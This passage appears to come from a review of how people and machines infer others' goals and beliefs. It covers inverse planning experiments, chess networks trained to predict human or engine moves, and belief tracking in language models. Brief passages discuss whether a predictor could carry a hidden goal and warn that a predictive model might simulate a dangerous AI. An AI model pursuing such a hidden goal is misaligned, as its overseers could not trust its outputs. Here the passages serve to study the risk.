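The aliens could see the whole maze, so the observer never had to consider what they believed. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to agents who can be ignorant or wrong. In one scenario, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the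 Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

People who watched this judged that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, although it was not in the scene. The teleological stance can't explain this judgement because it covers only the real situation, in which the student has no reason to walk past the truck where he eats and then back to it.

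The extended model adds two stages before the planner. The agent sees whatever is in its line of sight, then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The planner chooses actions that are good given those beliefs, with a small penalty for each step the agent takes. The observer works backwards from the walk to infer which combinations of beliefs and desires would have produced it. The model puts Dennett's rule about beliefs into mathematical form, since the agent believes what its experience has given it reason to believe.

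Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three rivals. One assumed that the agent always knows where the trucks are, and another that walking takes no effort. The third linked movements directly to judgements, without a planner, using 10 adjustable weights in one experiment and 48 in the other. The full model matched people's judgements closely in both experiments, and the comparisons showed that each part contributed to the fit. People could also use the agent's behaviour to work out facts they couldn't see. For example, if the student goes round the building and doesn't come back, there is probably a truck there, and he likes it better than the Korean one.

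Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, object that models of this kind generally start from beliefs instead of explaining how the target came to have them. In one of their examples, Sam reads "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn, but a friend she trusts has already told her to ignore the label. To know what Sam believes, an observer has to keep track of who told her what, in what order, and how credible each source was. The food-truck model explains some beliefs, but only those that come from looking. Their account builds a separate record of the target's sources, and they suggest that its output could feed into inverse planning. They have specified it formally but have not yet shown that it describes people.

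Researchers can also test a model by using it to create behaviour instead of fitting it to judgements afterwards. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, with cartoons of a robot and a piece of cheese that move around a kitchen. If the cheese is already where it wants to be, the best plan for a robot that wants to help may be to do nothing, so viewers can't tell that it cares. Chandra and colleagues instead searched for movements that would lead an inverse planner to assign a high probability to the robot helping. In one of their studies, viewers of such cartoons were nine times more likely to recognise the relationship between two characters. People's inferences must therefore resemble the model's closely enough for an animator to exploit them.

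### Sweets and electric shocks

Predictions of a person's actions often depend on what that person likes, which observers can learn from earlier choices. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) replaces the planner with a simpler model of choice, in which the value of an option is the sum of the values of the things in it. Jern, Lucas and Kemp showed 85 students 47 choices that other people had supposedly made between bags of sweets or sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person who made it liked a particular sweet or could tolerate a particular shock.

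Choosing one sweet over four other single sweets is strong evidence of liking it, but choosing a bag of four over a bag of one is little evidence of liking any of the four, because most people would take the bigger bag whatever their tastes. The model captures this difference by using both the probability that someone who liked the sweet would make the choice and the probability that people in general would make it. The rank correlation between the model's predictions and the students' average rankings was 0.98 for sweets. For shocks it was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on whether the model calculated tolerance of the shock on its own or relative to the others. Models that used only one of the two probabilities did much worse.

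Jern and colleagues also tried to predict the rankings from ten features of each choice, such as the number of options the person turned down. They fitted the features' weights to most of the choices and tested them on five others, repeating this 500 times with different divisions. For sweets, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the rankings, while the inverse model reached 0.98 on the same choices without any fitting. For shocks, though, a single feature matched the rankings better than the inverse model did for 21 of the 39 students. The best feature differed from student to student, so people may rely on various shortcuts when every option is unpleasant.

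In another experiment, 30 people judged that someone who picked the same sweet several times liked it more than someone who picked it once. If everyone always took the option they liked best, a repeated choice would provide no new information, so this judgment makes sense only if people think others choose somewhat unreliably. The people in this experiment were therefore not making the assumption of perfect rationality that Stich had accused Dennett's observers of making. But a softmax rule adds only random mistakes, so it cannot account for a specific weakness, such as small boys being bad at subtraction.

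### Costs and competence

In 2016, Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues gave the idea shared by these models a name, the naive utility calculus. They proposed that people understand one another by intuitively assuming that others choose what brings them the most reward after subtracting the cost. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), children attribute beliefs and desires in this way by age five.

The same action can take more effort for one person than for another, so it can reveal different things about them. Suppose that the view from a hilltop is worth 6 to one person and 2 to another, and that the effort of the climb counts as 3 against it. The first person climbs and the second doesn't. But if a bad knee raises the effort to 8, even the person who loves the view stays at the bottom. An observer who sees a fit walker stay at the bottom can conclude that the walker doesn't care much for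 the view, but should conclude little about how much a walker with a bad knee likes it.

Young children seem to consider how hard it would be for someone to help when they judge a refusal. In a 2015 experiment by Jara-Ettinger, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz, two characters refused to help, one more competent than the other. Children preferred the competent character but thought the other one was nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for that one.

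The calculus makes the rationality principle more flexible, since an observer can explain a surprising action by an unusual reward or an unusual cost.

### When the best plan is hard to find

Finding the best plan can take too much work for either the agent or the observer. A softmax rule poorly describes an agent who hasn't thought far enough ahead, because such an agent makes particular mistakes rather than random ones. One alternative is to model limited planning, as Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did in 2020 with agents who plan only part of the way, act, and then plan again. In 2021, Arwa Alanqary and colleagues extended this approach to agents who confuse one goal with a similar one, plan badly because they have limited resources, or carry out an action they didn't intend. Their model explained people's judgements better than models of nearly optimal agents did, both in a puzzle with locked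 doors and in a block-stacking task.

Whereas these models attribute limits to the agent being observed, *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) attributes them to the observer. In its example, a robot must collect three parts to make a key for an orange or a green door. The robot's initial path looks reasonable for the orange door, but there is a shorter way to collect the orange parts. A perfect inverse planner infers that the robot wants the green door, but people often say orange because they haven't noticed the shorter way.

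Nakahashi and Yamada added to inverse planning a bias towards plans that are easy to predict from what the agent has done so far. They tested the model with 47 adults, who watched an agent collect coloured shapes and judged which of four products it was trying to make. Across nine tasks, the biased model's judgements correlated with people's average ratings at 0.916, compared with 0.765 for full inverse planning. Full inverse planning did worse when the agent had more kinds of shape left to collect, and so more ways to finish.

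This comparison favours the biased model somewhat, because Nakahashi and Yamada chose tasks on which the two models disagreed. It still shows that people depart from full inverse planning in a predictable direction. The size of the bias varied between people, and a few showed none. The participants didn't collect the shapes themselves, so the experiment can't show whether those who overlooked short routes for the agent would also have overlooked them when planning their own.

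### Relationships and routines

Some costs have nothing to do with effort. Two people at a food truck could share a burrito by taking bites from it, or one of them could go and find a knife. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add the discomfort of intimate contact to the cost of an action:

cost = effort + risk × (1 − intimacy)^*γ*

Here risk measures how far the action exposes people to each other, intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and *γ* controls how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. Suppose the risk of sharing bites is 4 and *γ* is 1. The discomfort is 1 for close friends with an intimacy of 0.75, and 3 for colleagues with an intimacy of 0.25. If fetching a knife takes an effort of 2 and avoids the discomfort, the friends will tend to share bites and the colleagues to fetch the knife. With *β* at 1, the friends share bites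 with a probability of 0.73 and the colleagues with a probability of 0.27. An observer who thought both relationships equally likely before seeing two people share bites should then put the probability that they are friends at 0.73.

Chen and colleagues ran six experiments with 1,554 people, who read short stories and inferred what the characters wanted, how they were related and what their surroundings were like. The inverse-planning model captured these inferences. To apply it to everyday situations, the researchers had a language model list what else the characters could have done and score each alternative for effort, risk and how well it satisfied the characters' desires. The planner then compared only a handful of actions. This makes inverse planning more plausible as something people do in daily life, but the explanation now depends largely on knowing which alternatives are relevant,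 which the planner doesn't supply.

Other models predict actions without a planner. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that people understand many situations through scripts, which are stored sequences of typical actions, such as ordering, eating and paying in a restaurant. Later programs learned routines from records of behaviour, including a 2004 model of how people travel around a city. Baker and colleagues point out that such models need either a large set of observed actions or probabilities supplied in advance, whereas a planner can predict what an agent will do in a new situation.

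Kunal Jha and colleagues returned to routines in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025). Their method has a language model write short programs that could have produced a person's behaviour, rather than inferring what the person believes and wants. It then works out how probable each program is, given what the person did. A program for the neighbour who always collects parcels by the road might be "on Fridays, take the road to the depot". It would correctly predict that the neighbour will ignore the new hill path, which a planner gets wrong. But a program that only describes a routine does not predict what the neighbour will do if the road is closed, so an observer would still need to work out a plan.

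### Whose planner does the observer use?

Baker and colleagues accept that their 2009 model fits either a theory or a simulation account, although they set out to formalise an intuitive theory of mind and one of them, Saxe, had already argued against simulation. The observer might work backwards through a theory of how rational agents act (information-based simulation) or through the planning process that chooses the observer's own actions (off-line simulation).

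The model favours the information-based reading because it includes the penalty for each step, how often the agent's goals change and how reliably the agent chooses. An observer's own planner is reliable to some degree, but it doesn't need to represent that reliability. People also seem to adjust their estimate of the agent's reliability to what they know about the agent. In the second maze experiment, where the best value of *β* was lowest, the instructions said that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may have led people to expect less orderly behaviour.

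Working backwards also requires probabilities for actions that the agent would rarely choose. The observer of the circular path needs to know that someone going to the post office would turn left 12% of the time. An off-line decision process produces a single decision, which here would usually be to turn right. To get the 12%, the observer would have to run the process many times or notice how attractive each option seemed. The second is quite possible, because the process has to compare options before it picks one. But the observer would then be doing more than in Goldman's original account, in which the observer only reads off the decision.

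Even if the planner is the observer's own, it supplies only P(actions | goal). The observer also needs a prior for how common each goal is, which the planner doesn't provide. Jern and colleagues suggest that people may base their priors on their own preferences. They cite a study by Yesim Orhun and Oleg Urminsky in which people's attitudes to political candidates affected what they thought others felt about the same candidates, even when the others had voted differently. Such priors would produce egocentric errors whichever planner the observer used.

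### Gordon's case for reuse

In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Robert Gordon (2025) argues that inverse planning is properly a simulation theory. He says that someone who works backwards through a theory of planning isn't using their capacity to plan, and suggests calling this "inverse plan-theorizing". In true inverse planning, he says, observers would use their own planner to try out ways of generating the action until one matched what the target did. He asks why the brain would also build a model of planning if this is enough to find the goal.

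This is the old argument from economy, and Stich and Nichols's reply about the extra machinery still applies. On Gordon's account, that machinery would have to be fairly elaborate. People keep acting while they interpret others, so he thinks the planner is used for both at the same time.

Gordon also argues from the comparison with vision that if seeing means reversing the physical process that produces a scene, then understanding an action should mean reversing the physical process that produces actions, not a theory of that process. But the comparison better supports the view that observers use a theory. Light bounces off objects outside the head, and the visual system can't run that process in either direction, so it has to use some kind of model of how scenes produce images. Planning is different because the observer does have the process itself, but that is the ordinary argument for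 simulation, and the comparison with vision doesn't strengthen it.

Gordon's most interesting proposal is that the facts in an observer's planner apply to both the observer and the other person unless a prediction goes wrong. He calls this default agent-neutral coding. When someone steps aside to avoid a puddle, the observer's planner already contains the fact that there is a puddle, and the observer doesn't need to attribute that fact to anyone. If the other person walks straight into the puddle while looking at a phone, the observer disconnects the fact from the planner for that person. To handle a false belief, the observer must also add something untrue, such as that the treasure is still where its owner left it.

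Like Gordon's earlier account, this requires neither introspection nor an inference from oneself to others. It also explains why attributing a false belief takes more work than attributing knowledge. Gordon claims that agent-neutral coding requires simulation, but Stich and Nichols had already described how an observer with a theory could assume by default that others share the observer's own beliefs. Saxe told Gordon in 2020 that she agrees people mostly explain actions by facts, though she had not given up her theory-based approach. Gordon can fairly say that reuse makes the default automatic, whereas a theorist has to add it. Simulation therefore explains the default more simply, though a theory could also explain it.

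As direct evidence of reuse, he cites experiments in which watching a movement interferes with making a different one, especially when the movement has a visible goal. He infers that the two activities compete for the same resources. They may well, but the interference might affect only the control of movement. The evidence from people born without arms makes it unlikely that observers need that control to understand what others are doing. A planner that chooses between goals and routes could still be separate.

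### What could settle it

Even a perfect fit to people's judgements could not show whose planner they use, and the models are not specific enough to identify one decision process. Jern and colleagues tried two other rules for turning values into choices in place of the softmax rule, and the correlation for sweets stayed between 0.96 and 0.98. Because all three rules fit this well, the result can't show which of them, if any, people use to choose their own sweets.

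Mazes are especially poor tests for distinguishing the rationality-principle account from the simulation account, because most people can find a short path across a small grid. Tasks in which people plan badly would be more useful. Baker and colleagues proposed measuring how observers plan for themselves, then testing whether a model built from those plans predicts how they interpret other people's actions.

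The shape-collecting task would be a good way to test whether observers use their own planners when they reason about an agent. Researchers could have each person collect the parts themselves, note which short routes they overlook, and later show them an agent facing similar choices. If observers do use their own planners, each person's errors about the agent should match their own route errors more closely than they match other people's. Doing badly at both tasks wouldn't be enough evidence, since people who are tired or bored may do badly at everything.

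A match between individual errors could also arise if people had built a theory of planning from a lifetime of watching themselves plan. To rule this out, researchers need to create a bias too recent for people to have learned from it. Stuchlý and colleagues came close to this when they showed people runs of good or poor gambles. A similar experiment on planning could train people on mazes where a certain kind of turn never helps, until they stop considering it. If they then expect an untrained stranger to ignore the same turns, they are probably using their own planner, which the training changed. The researchers would have to check that people hadn't concluded that such turns are useless for everyone.

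Mental load provides another, weaker test. Someone who is trying to remember a long number may plan only a step or two ahead. If people use the same planner for their own decisions and for predicting others, an observer under this load should expect others to plan only a step or two ahead as well. But a separate model of planning also needs memory to run, and might cut its search short too. Gordon's claim that the planner does both jobs at once suggests a more specific test. Planning a route should interfere more with predicting someone else's route than with an equally hard task that doesn't involve planning, such as judging which of two maps is larger.

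The test that Stich and Nichols proposed for patients with brain damage would also work for planning. Researchers could find a patient who can no longer plan a simple set of errands and ask them what order a healthy person would do the errands in. A sensible answer would count against reuse if the errands were unfamiliar, since the patient might remember the usual order of familiar ones. A poor answer would be less informative, because an injury can easily damage two neighbouring mechanisms.

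## What a machine trained on human behaviour could learn, 2018–2026

Researchers can train a predictor on nothing but records of people's choices, then inspect its planning and change one part of it, neither of which they can do with a person. The predictor begins with no knowledge of people and no choices of its own, and researchers can record and alter every step of its computation. They could therefore answer some questions about mechanism for machines that remain open for human observers.

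### What training rewards

During training, the predictor receives a situation and gives a probability to each thing the person might do next. The training procedure then looks up what the person did and calculates a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −log(probability given to what the person did)

Training adjusts the network to lower its average loss over a very large number of examples. The loss formula has no terms for goals, costs or beliefs, or for how the network arrived at its probabilities. A network that compares routes therefore receives the same loss as one that recalls what walkers usually do, if both give the same probabilities.

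The loss is lower when predictions match what people do, even when what they do is inefficient. Suppose that 80 of 100 walkers keep to the old road out of habit after an easier hill path opens. A predictor that assigns the road a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50, using natural logarithms. One that works out the efficient route and assigns 0.8 to the hill path has an average loss of 1.33. Where people regularly depart from the efficient action, training therefore shifts the predictor's predictions away from it too.

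In "Machine Theory of Mind" (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network, ToMnet, to predict what artificial agents would do next by observing them collect coloured objects in small grids. Some of the agents could see only nearby squares. When an object moved while such an agent couldn't see it, ToMnet predicted that the agent would head for the old location. The researchers had not built in a planner or a concept of belief. ToMnet also never acted in the grids itself, so it can't have predicted the agents by running its own decisions off-line, but how it did predict them remains open.

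### Three processes that would lower the loss

The simplest possibility is that the network stores regularities in behaviour, such as that people who want a parcel take the road, and combines them when a situation resembles several it has seen. A second possibility is that it infers the target's goal and passes it to a general planner, which works out how to reach it. This would be inverse planning, except that the network would have to learn the planner during training. If the network also acts, a third possibility is that it reuses the mechanism that selects its own actions, running it on the target's situation.

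| Process | Cost | Typical error | Unfamiliar goal or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored regularities | Many examples and much storage, but little computation per prediction | Expecting the usual action when it no longer makes sense | Fails unless something similar occurred in training |
| Inferred goal and general solver | A solver to learn, and computation for every prediction | Expecting people to be too efficient | Copes if the network can represent the goal and the obstacle |
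| Reuse of own action selection | Little extra storage, but some way to set up the target's situation | Giving the target the system's own preferences, knowledge or limits | Copes as well as the system would itself |

Suppose that the neighbour who collects parcels is training for a race and wants the more tiring route. The long flat road tires a healthy walker more than the short climb, so the neighbour will take the road. A network that has stored what walkers do when a hill is easier will predict the hill. A network with a solver can keep its estimates of effort, look for the highest total instead of the lowest, and predict the road. A delivery robot that reuses its own route planner can also give it the pretend goal of finding the more tiring route. But if slopes are as hard for the robot's wheels as they are for the observer with the bad knee, it will wrongly predict the hill.

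A network could combine these processes, using stored regularities for common situations and some calculation for rare ones, since training does not favour using only one. If nearly all the examples are routine, the ability to calculate will lower the loss only a little, and the network may never develop it. A network also performs a fixed number of steps for each output, which limits how far it can search unless it can write out intermediate results and continue from them.

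Reuse also requires an earlier decision process to borrow. A system that has only predicted has none, so it can't simulate off-line in the sense that Goldman and Gordon meant. It could do so once its developers also trained it to act, as they do when they turn a network that predicts text into an assistant that carries out tasks. But this would reverse the order that simulation theory describes in people, because the mechanism that predicts people would come first, and further training may build the assistant's decisions out of it. In Hurley's terms, the assistant might then be reusing that mechanism to make its own choices.

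### Whether predicting an optimizer takes an optimizer

Someone who could predict every move of a chess champion could play like the champion by making the predicted moves. This suggests that a sufficiently accurate predictor of skilled people must contain something equally skilled. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" (2023) that prediction can be harder than the original task. If a web page lists the product of two large primes followed by the primes, its author only had to multiply, but a predictor that reads from left to right has to factor the product.

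Predicting an expert's moves, searching for good moves and having a goal are three different things. Some people conflate them when they conclude from arguments like this that an accurate predictor must simulate or become an optimizer (a system that searches for the option that best serves a goal). Perfect predictions of a champion would be as good as the champion's moves, but the predictor might make them using learned shortcuts instead of searching through possible moves. Even if it did search, that would not give it a goal of its own. It might work out the best move for White and then, one turn later, the best reply for Black, without favouring either side.

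A system has a goal of its own if it selects its outputs for their effects and would select different ones if those worked better. A chess predictor that can identify the winning move but still gives most of the probability to a beginner's blunder is not trying to win. Its low loss doesn't prove that it has no other goal, since a system with a hidden goal might predict accurately to achieve it. Training might happen to produce such a system, but the need to predict goal-directed people doesn't imply that it will.

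Chess can be used to test whether a system needs to search in order to predict the results of a search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the engine Stockfish 16, which searches through future moves, to score about 15 billion moves. They then trained networks to predict the scores from the current position. The largest network plays whichever move has the highest predicted score, without any explicit search. It reached an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have memorised its moves, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before.

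Against other programs, the network was rated 2299, below the 2713 of the Stockfish version that had supplied the scores it learned from. So a predictor can get much of the benefit of search without a separate search program. The network might still be looking ahead internally, and playing strength alone can't show whether it is.

### Look-ahead inside a network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network that proposes moves for the engine Leela Chess Zero. The network learns to match how often Leela's search explores each move, so it too predicts an optimizer. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly and copied the network's internal activity for one square of the altered board into its processing of the original.

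If the network was looking ahead, the square where the player's second move would land should already affect its choice of the first. Replacing the activity on that square lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the most influential square in each puzzle that was not involved in either move or in the alteration had an average effect that would reduce 50% to about 37%. The researchers could also read the player's best second move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the work and reported look-ahead of up to seven moves, which included alternative lines of play and varied with the position.

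This is good evidence that training a network to predict the results of a search can produce something like a search inside it. It doesn't show that the network looks ahead in every position, because Jenner and colleagues picked positions that are hard to judge at a glance. The network was also trained to match a superhuman engine, and a network trained to predict people's moves would benefit less from looking far ahead.

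Look-ahead doesn't always determine the output either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen at each stage of its processing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move ranked first partway through but not at the end. These puzzles also showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found. Most of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers counteracted a growing weight on safe play in the later stages, the network recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

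The network therefore seems to combine two of the candidate processes, calculating a line of play that a general tendency then outweighs. A researcher who saw only the final moves might conclude that it never found the winning line.

### Predicting human chess players

Before 2020, programmers usually made chess engines easier to beat by limiting how many moves ahead they searched. This gives a model of a player who is rational but short-sighted. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, compared the moves of 15 versions of Stockfish, with different search limits, to those of human players. The stronger versions generally predicted people's moves better at almost every level of skill, including among weak players. Weak players do search less deeply, but their mistakes evidently differ from those of a good player who stops searching early.

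Their alternative, Maia, uses the same kind of network as Leela but learns from human games and does no search. They trained nine versions on games by players of different ratings, and each version was best at predicting players near the rating it had learned from. Maia could therefore learn the particular mistakes players make at a given level, which Dennett's observer did not know.

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) later tested whether adding search to Maia would improve its predictions. Their program explored 50 lines of play for each move, and a setting controlled how far it could depart from Maia's original probabilities. At the best setting, it correctly predicted 51.3% of moves by players rated about 1100, compared with 51.1% for Maia alone, and 54.3% of moves by players rated about 1900, compared with 53.2%. At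 the setting that allowed the largest departure from Maia, accuracy fell to 47.4% and 52.4%, lower than Maia alone.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger system called Allie, which also learned how long people think. It searches more in positions where it expects a person to take longer. Search raised its overall accuracy at predicting moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the gain appeared among players rated 2300 or higher. But against opponents rated around 2500, search raised Allie's performance rating from 2136 to 2528. Without search, the predictor makes some blunders that a strong player would avoid. A single one can lose the game, but they are such a small share of all moves that they hardly affect accuracy.

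*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which ended Allie's lead in accuracy with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters and no search. The table compares the systems on the same 884,049 positions.

| System | Added search | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | No | 55.7% |
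| Allie | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | No | 57.1% |

Maia-3 predicts players' moves better when it receives the previous seven positions as well as the current one. Earlier positions hardly ever change which move is best, so the improvement probably comes from information about the player's plans or habits. Monroe and colleagues used the same architecture to make Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger, so this kind of network can either model people or play at a superhuman level, depending on what it is trained to match.

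*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about when search helps. Matilda takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, has an engine score each one, and learns how much to adjust Maia-3's probabilities based on the scores. For players rated above 3000, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly in fast games from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson also trained two smaller versions that were identical except that only one received the scores. The scores improved the fit to human moves by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000.

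In fast games between players rated below 2800, Matilda had no engine scores, so its small gains there are little evidence about the effect of search. A parallel experiment with the board game Go provides some evidence. Adding scores from a search made almost no difference to predictions of strong amateurs' moves but improved predictions of professionals' moves by about 2%. The improvement was similar for games from 2014–15, mostly before professionals could learn from superhuman Go programs, so they were unlikely to be just repeating moves memorised from those programs.

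A solver therefore seems to help most when the person being predicted is good at solving the same problem. For ordinary players, what people usually do in similar positions already accounts for most of what can be predicted, and search adds little. Maia-3 may still look ahead, but Matilda's results show that any looking ahead it does falls short of a grandmaster's. Because Maia-3 represents each square separately, as Leela's network does, researchers could apply Jenner and colleagues' tests to it directly.

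### An expert's knowledge behind a beginner's move

A model that predicts players of many skill levels might represent less of the board when it predicts beginners, or it might represent just as much and use it differently. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied this in Maia-2, a single network that takes the player's rating as an input. They selected positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They then tested whether simple classifiers could detect 172 features of the position, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and the rating made almost no difference to their accuracy.

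Next, the researchers retrained only the network's last layer, which converts this activity into moves. At the lowest ratings, the proportion of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Retraining could have taught the last layer the answers, but the proportion still reached 80.0% when the layer learned only from the network's activity at the highest rating. The activity at the lowest ratings apparently already contained the information needed to choose the better move.

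Jiao and colleagues' results show that a network can predict a beginner's move while representing much that the beginner would miss. A predictor can therefore learn to avoid egocentric errors, as long as its training includes enough examples of people who lack its knowledge. Maia-2 is a little like Dennett's observer, who starts from a rational agent and revises downward, but Jiao and colleagues did not show that the network works out the expert's move first and then weakens it. The features they tested also describe only the current position, not plans several moves long.

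It is less clear how well such learning carries over to new situations. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) offers a small test, because it has Maia and Leela play as a team, which can lead Maia into positions that people seldom reach. It reports that Maia still favoured captures and checks in those positions, as people do, but did not avoid backward moves more than Leela did. The comparison is only with Leela, so Maia might lack the human bias against backward moves in ordinary positions too.

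### The assistant as a character

Networks that predict text have to model far more than two players and a board. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", a writer using the name janus proposed that such a network is best understood as something like a set of physical laws. On this view, the network takes the start of a text and simulates characters who could plausibly continue it, but it is distinct from all of them, including the AI assistant. Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed the idea in "Conditioning Predictive Models" (2023), which considers how people could get useful work from a system that only predicts. They warned that asking for work beyond human ability might lead the system to predict what a dangerous AI would write.

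In a 2025 essay, "the void", the blogger nostalgebraist argued that developers had described the assistant character so thinly that the network had to infer what that character was like. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic set out a "persona selection model", in which a network first learns to produce many characters and further training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They left open how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains.

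Despite the name, janus's simulators do not simulate in Goldman's sense. They produce characters from what they have learned about people, which is closer to the information-based simulation that Nichols and colleagues contrasted with the off-line kind. But if the character view is right, the same mechanism produces both the assistant's choices and its predictions about other people, given different descriptions of who is choosing. Neither would be the mechanism's original use, so egocentric errors would arise only if the description of the assistant affected the mechanism while it was predicting someone else.

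One objection is that further training does more than select a character. Developers reward assistants for results such as a program that passes its tests, and these rewards can create skills and tendencies that no character in the original text had. The more of this training an assistant receives, the less its origins as a predictor may explain its behaviour. The view is also hard to refute, since somebody can always describe a character who would have behaved as the assistant did. It is testable only if its proponents specify in advance which traits should appear together. As the chess results illustrate, a network may also hold information that the character it is producing lacks, so describing the character does not fully describe the system.

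### Who believes what

To predict what characters in a story will do, a language model has to keep track of what each of them knows. Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang looked for signs of this in "Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others" (2024). Simple classifiers could determine from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true from a character's point of view and, separately, whether it was true given everything in the story. Shifting the activity along the directions the classifiers had found changed the model's answers to questions about false beliefs.

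Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the process in more detail in "Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs" (2025). Their stories have two characters who each put a drink into a container and may or may not see what the other does. The model they studied attaches internal markers to each character, object and state based on their order of appearance. When asked what a character believes, the model uses these markers to look back and retrieve the matching state. If told that one character can see the other, the model uses a further marker to retrieve what the second character did as well.

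This looks like stored knowledge about how people come to have beliefs. The model seems to follow a procedure for recording who saw what, much like the record of sources that Gurney and Marsella proposed. It doesn't appear to start from its own view and suppress it, although Zhu and colleagues' separate representations would be compatible with that. Neither study provides evidence on whether a model reuses its own decision process to predict other people's actions, because the models made no choices of their own. The "self" in Zhu and colleagues' title refers only to what the model can tell from the whole story.

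### Machines designed to use themselves as the model

Some researchers have deliberately built reuse into machines. Polceanu and Buche (2014), in *Towards A Theory-Of-Mind-Inspired Generic Decision-Making Framework*, describe an early example, an animated mouse called Max that interpreted another mouse's movements with the same representations it used for its own. They found that such systems do well with targets similar to themselves, but that greater differences make it harder to map the target's body and abilities onto the system's own. They concluded that a machine must also be able to build separate models of others. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, combines the two approaches, proposing that a machine first use its own thinking to simulate an agent it knows nothing about, then keep revising the model as evidence comes in.

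Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, put a similar idea into practice. Their system has to pick out the agent in a scene and work out what it is trying to do, without anyone labelling its actions. It begins with a copy of a network that has already learned to act in a different task. It then adjusts the copy to predict how the scene will change, with a total penalty that, in simplified form, is:

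total = prediction error + uncertainty about the agent's action + distance from the original network

The last term keeps the model of the other agent close to the system's own way of acting unless the evidence requires a change. In the test, the original network had learned to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid. The target was an agent whose goal was to reach the lower-left edge, and a decoy moved at random. After 35 rounds of training, the system's imitation of the target did far better than a random walk and almost as well as the target itself.

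Kuhn and colleagues hope that a machine like this could eventually combine other agents' aims with its own and so come to care about them. So far they have tested only the modelling of others. They did not compare their system with one that started from random weights, so the experiment can't show that knowing how to collect food helped. The tasks were similar, and they acknowledge that they have not tested agents that differ more.

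They cite Gordon and Goldman as inspiration, but their method differs from off-line simulation. Goldman's observer feeds pretend desires into an unchanged decision process, whereas this system changes the process until it fits the target. It uses its own way of acting as a starting estimate, as people in Tarantola's experiment used their own preferences. The system ends up with two networks, one for acting and one for predicting, like the two matching mechanisms in Heal's imagined mind. Changing the acting network after that would not change the predictions.

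### An intervention that would show reuse

That last point suggests a test for any machine that both acts and predicts others' actions. Researchers could alter the mechanism that selects the machine's own actions and see whether its predictions change to match. Suppose they find a pattern of internal activity that makes a system more cautious when it chooses between gambles for itself. They could add the same pattern while the system predicts what an average person would choose. If the system reuses its own decision process to make predictions, it should predict that the person will be more cautious too, by a similar amount. If it uses a separate model of people, its predictions should not change.

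The experiment would need several controls. The pattern might change how the system reads the odds, which would affect both tasks even if they relied on separate decision mechanisms. Stuchlý and colleagues' experiment on people leaves a similar doubt. Researchers could check for this in the system by asking it to state the odds and payoffs. In a language model, the pattern might only make cautious words more likely, so the options should have arbitrary labels. A random pattern of the same strength should have little effect. In Jiao and colleagues' work, strengthening relevant features raised the proportion of best moves to 42.7%, while strengthening random ones raised it only to 16.3%.

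Intervening is most informative after a network has represented the options and the person choosing, but before it has settled on an option. The network probably uses the same early layers to read any description of a gamble, whoever is choosing, so a change there would affect everything that follows. Researchers could also run the test in reverse, by finding a pattern that seems to change only predictions about other people and checking whether it also changes the system's own choices. If the assistant is one character among many, some patterns should affect every character's choices and others only the assistant's.

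## Tests of how language models predict people, 2024–2026

### Predicting choices between gambles

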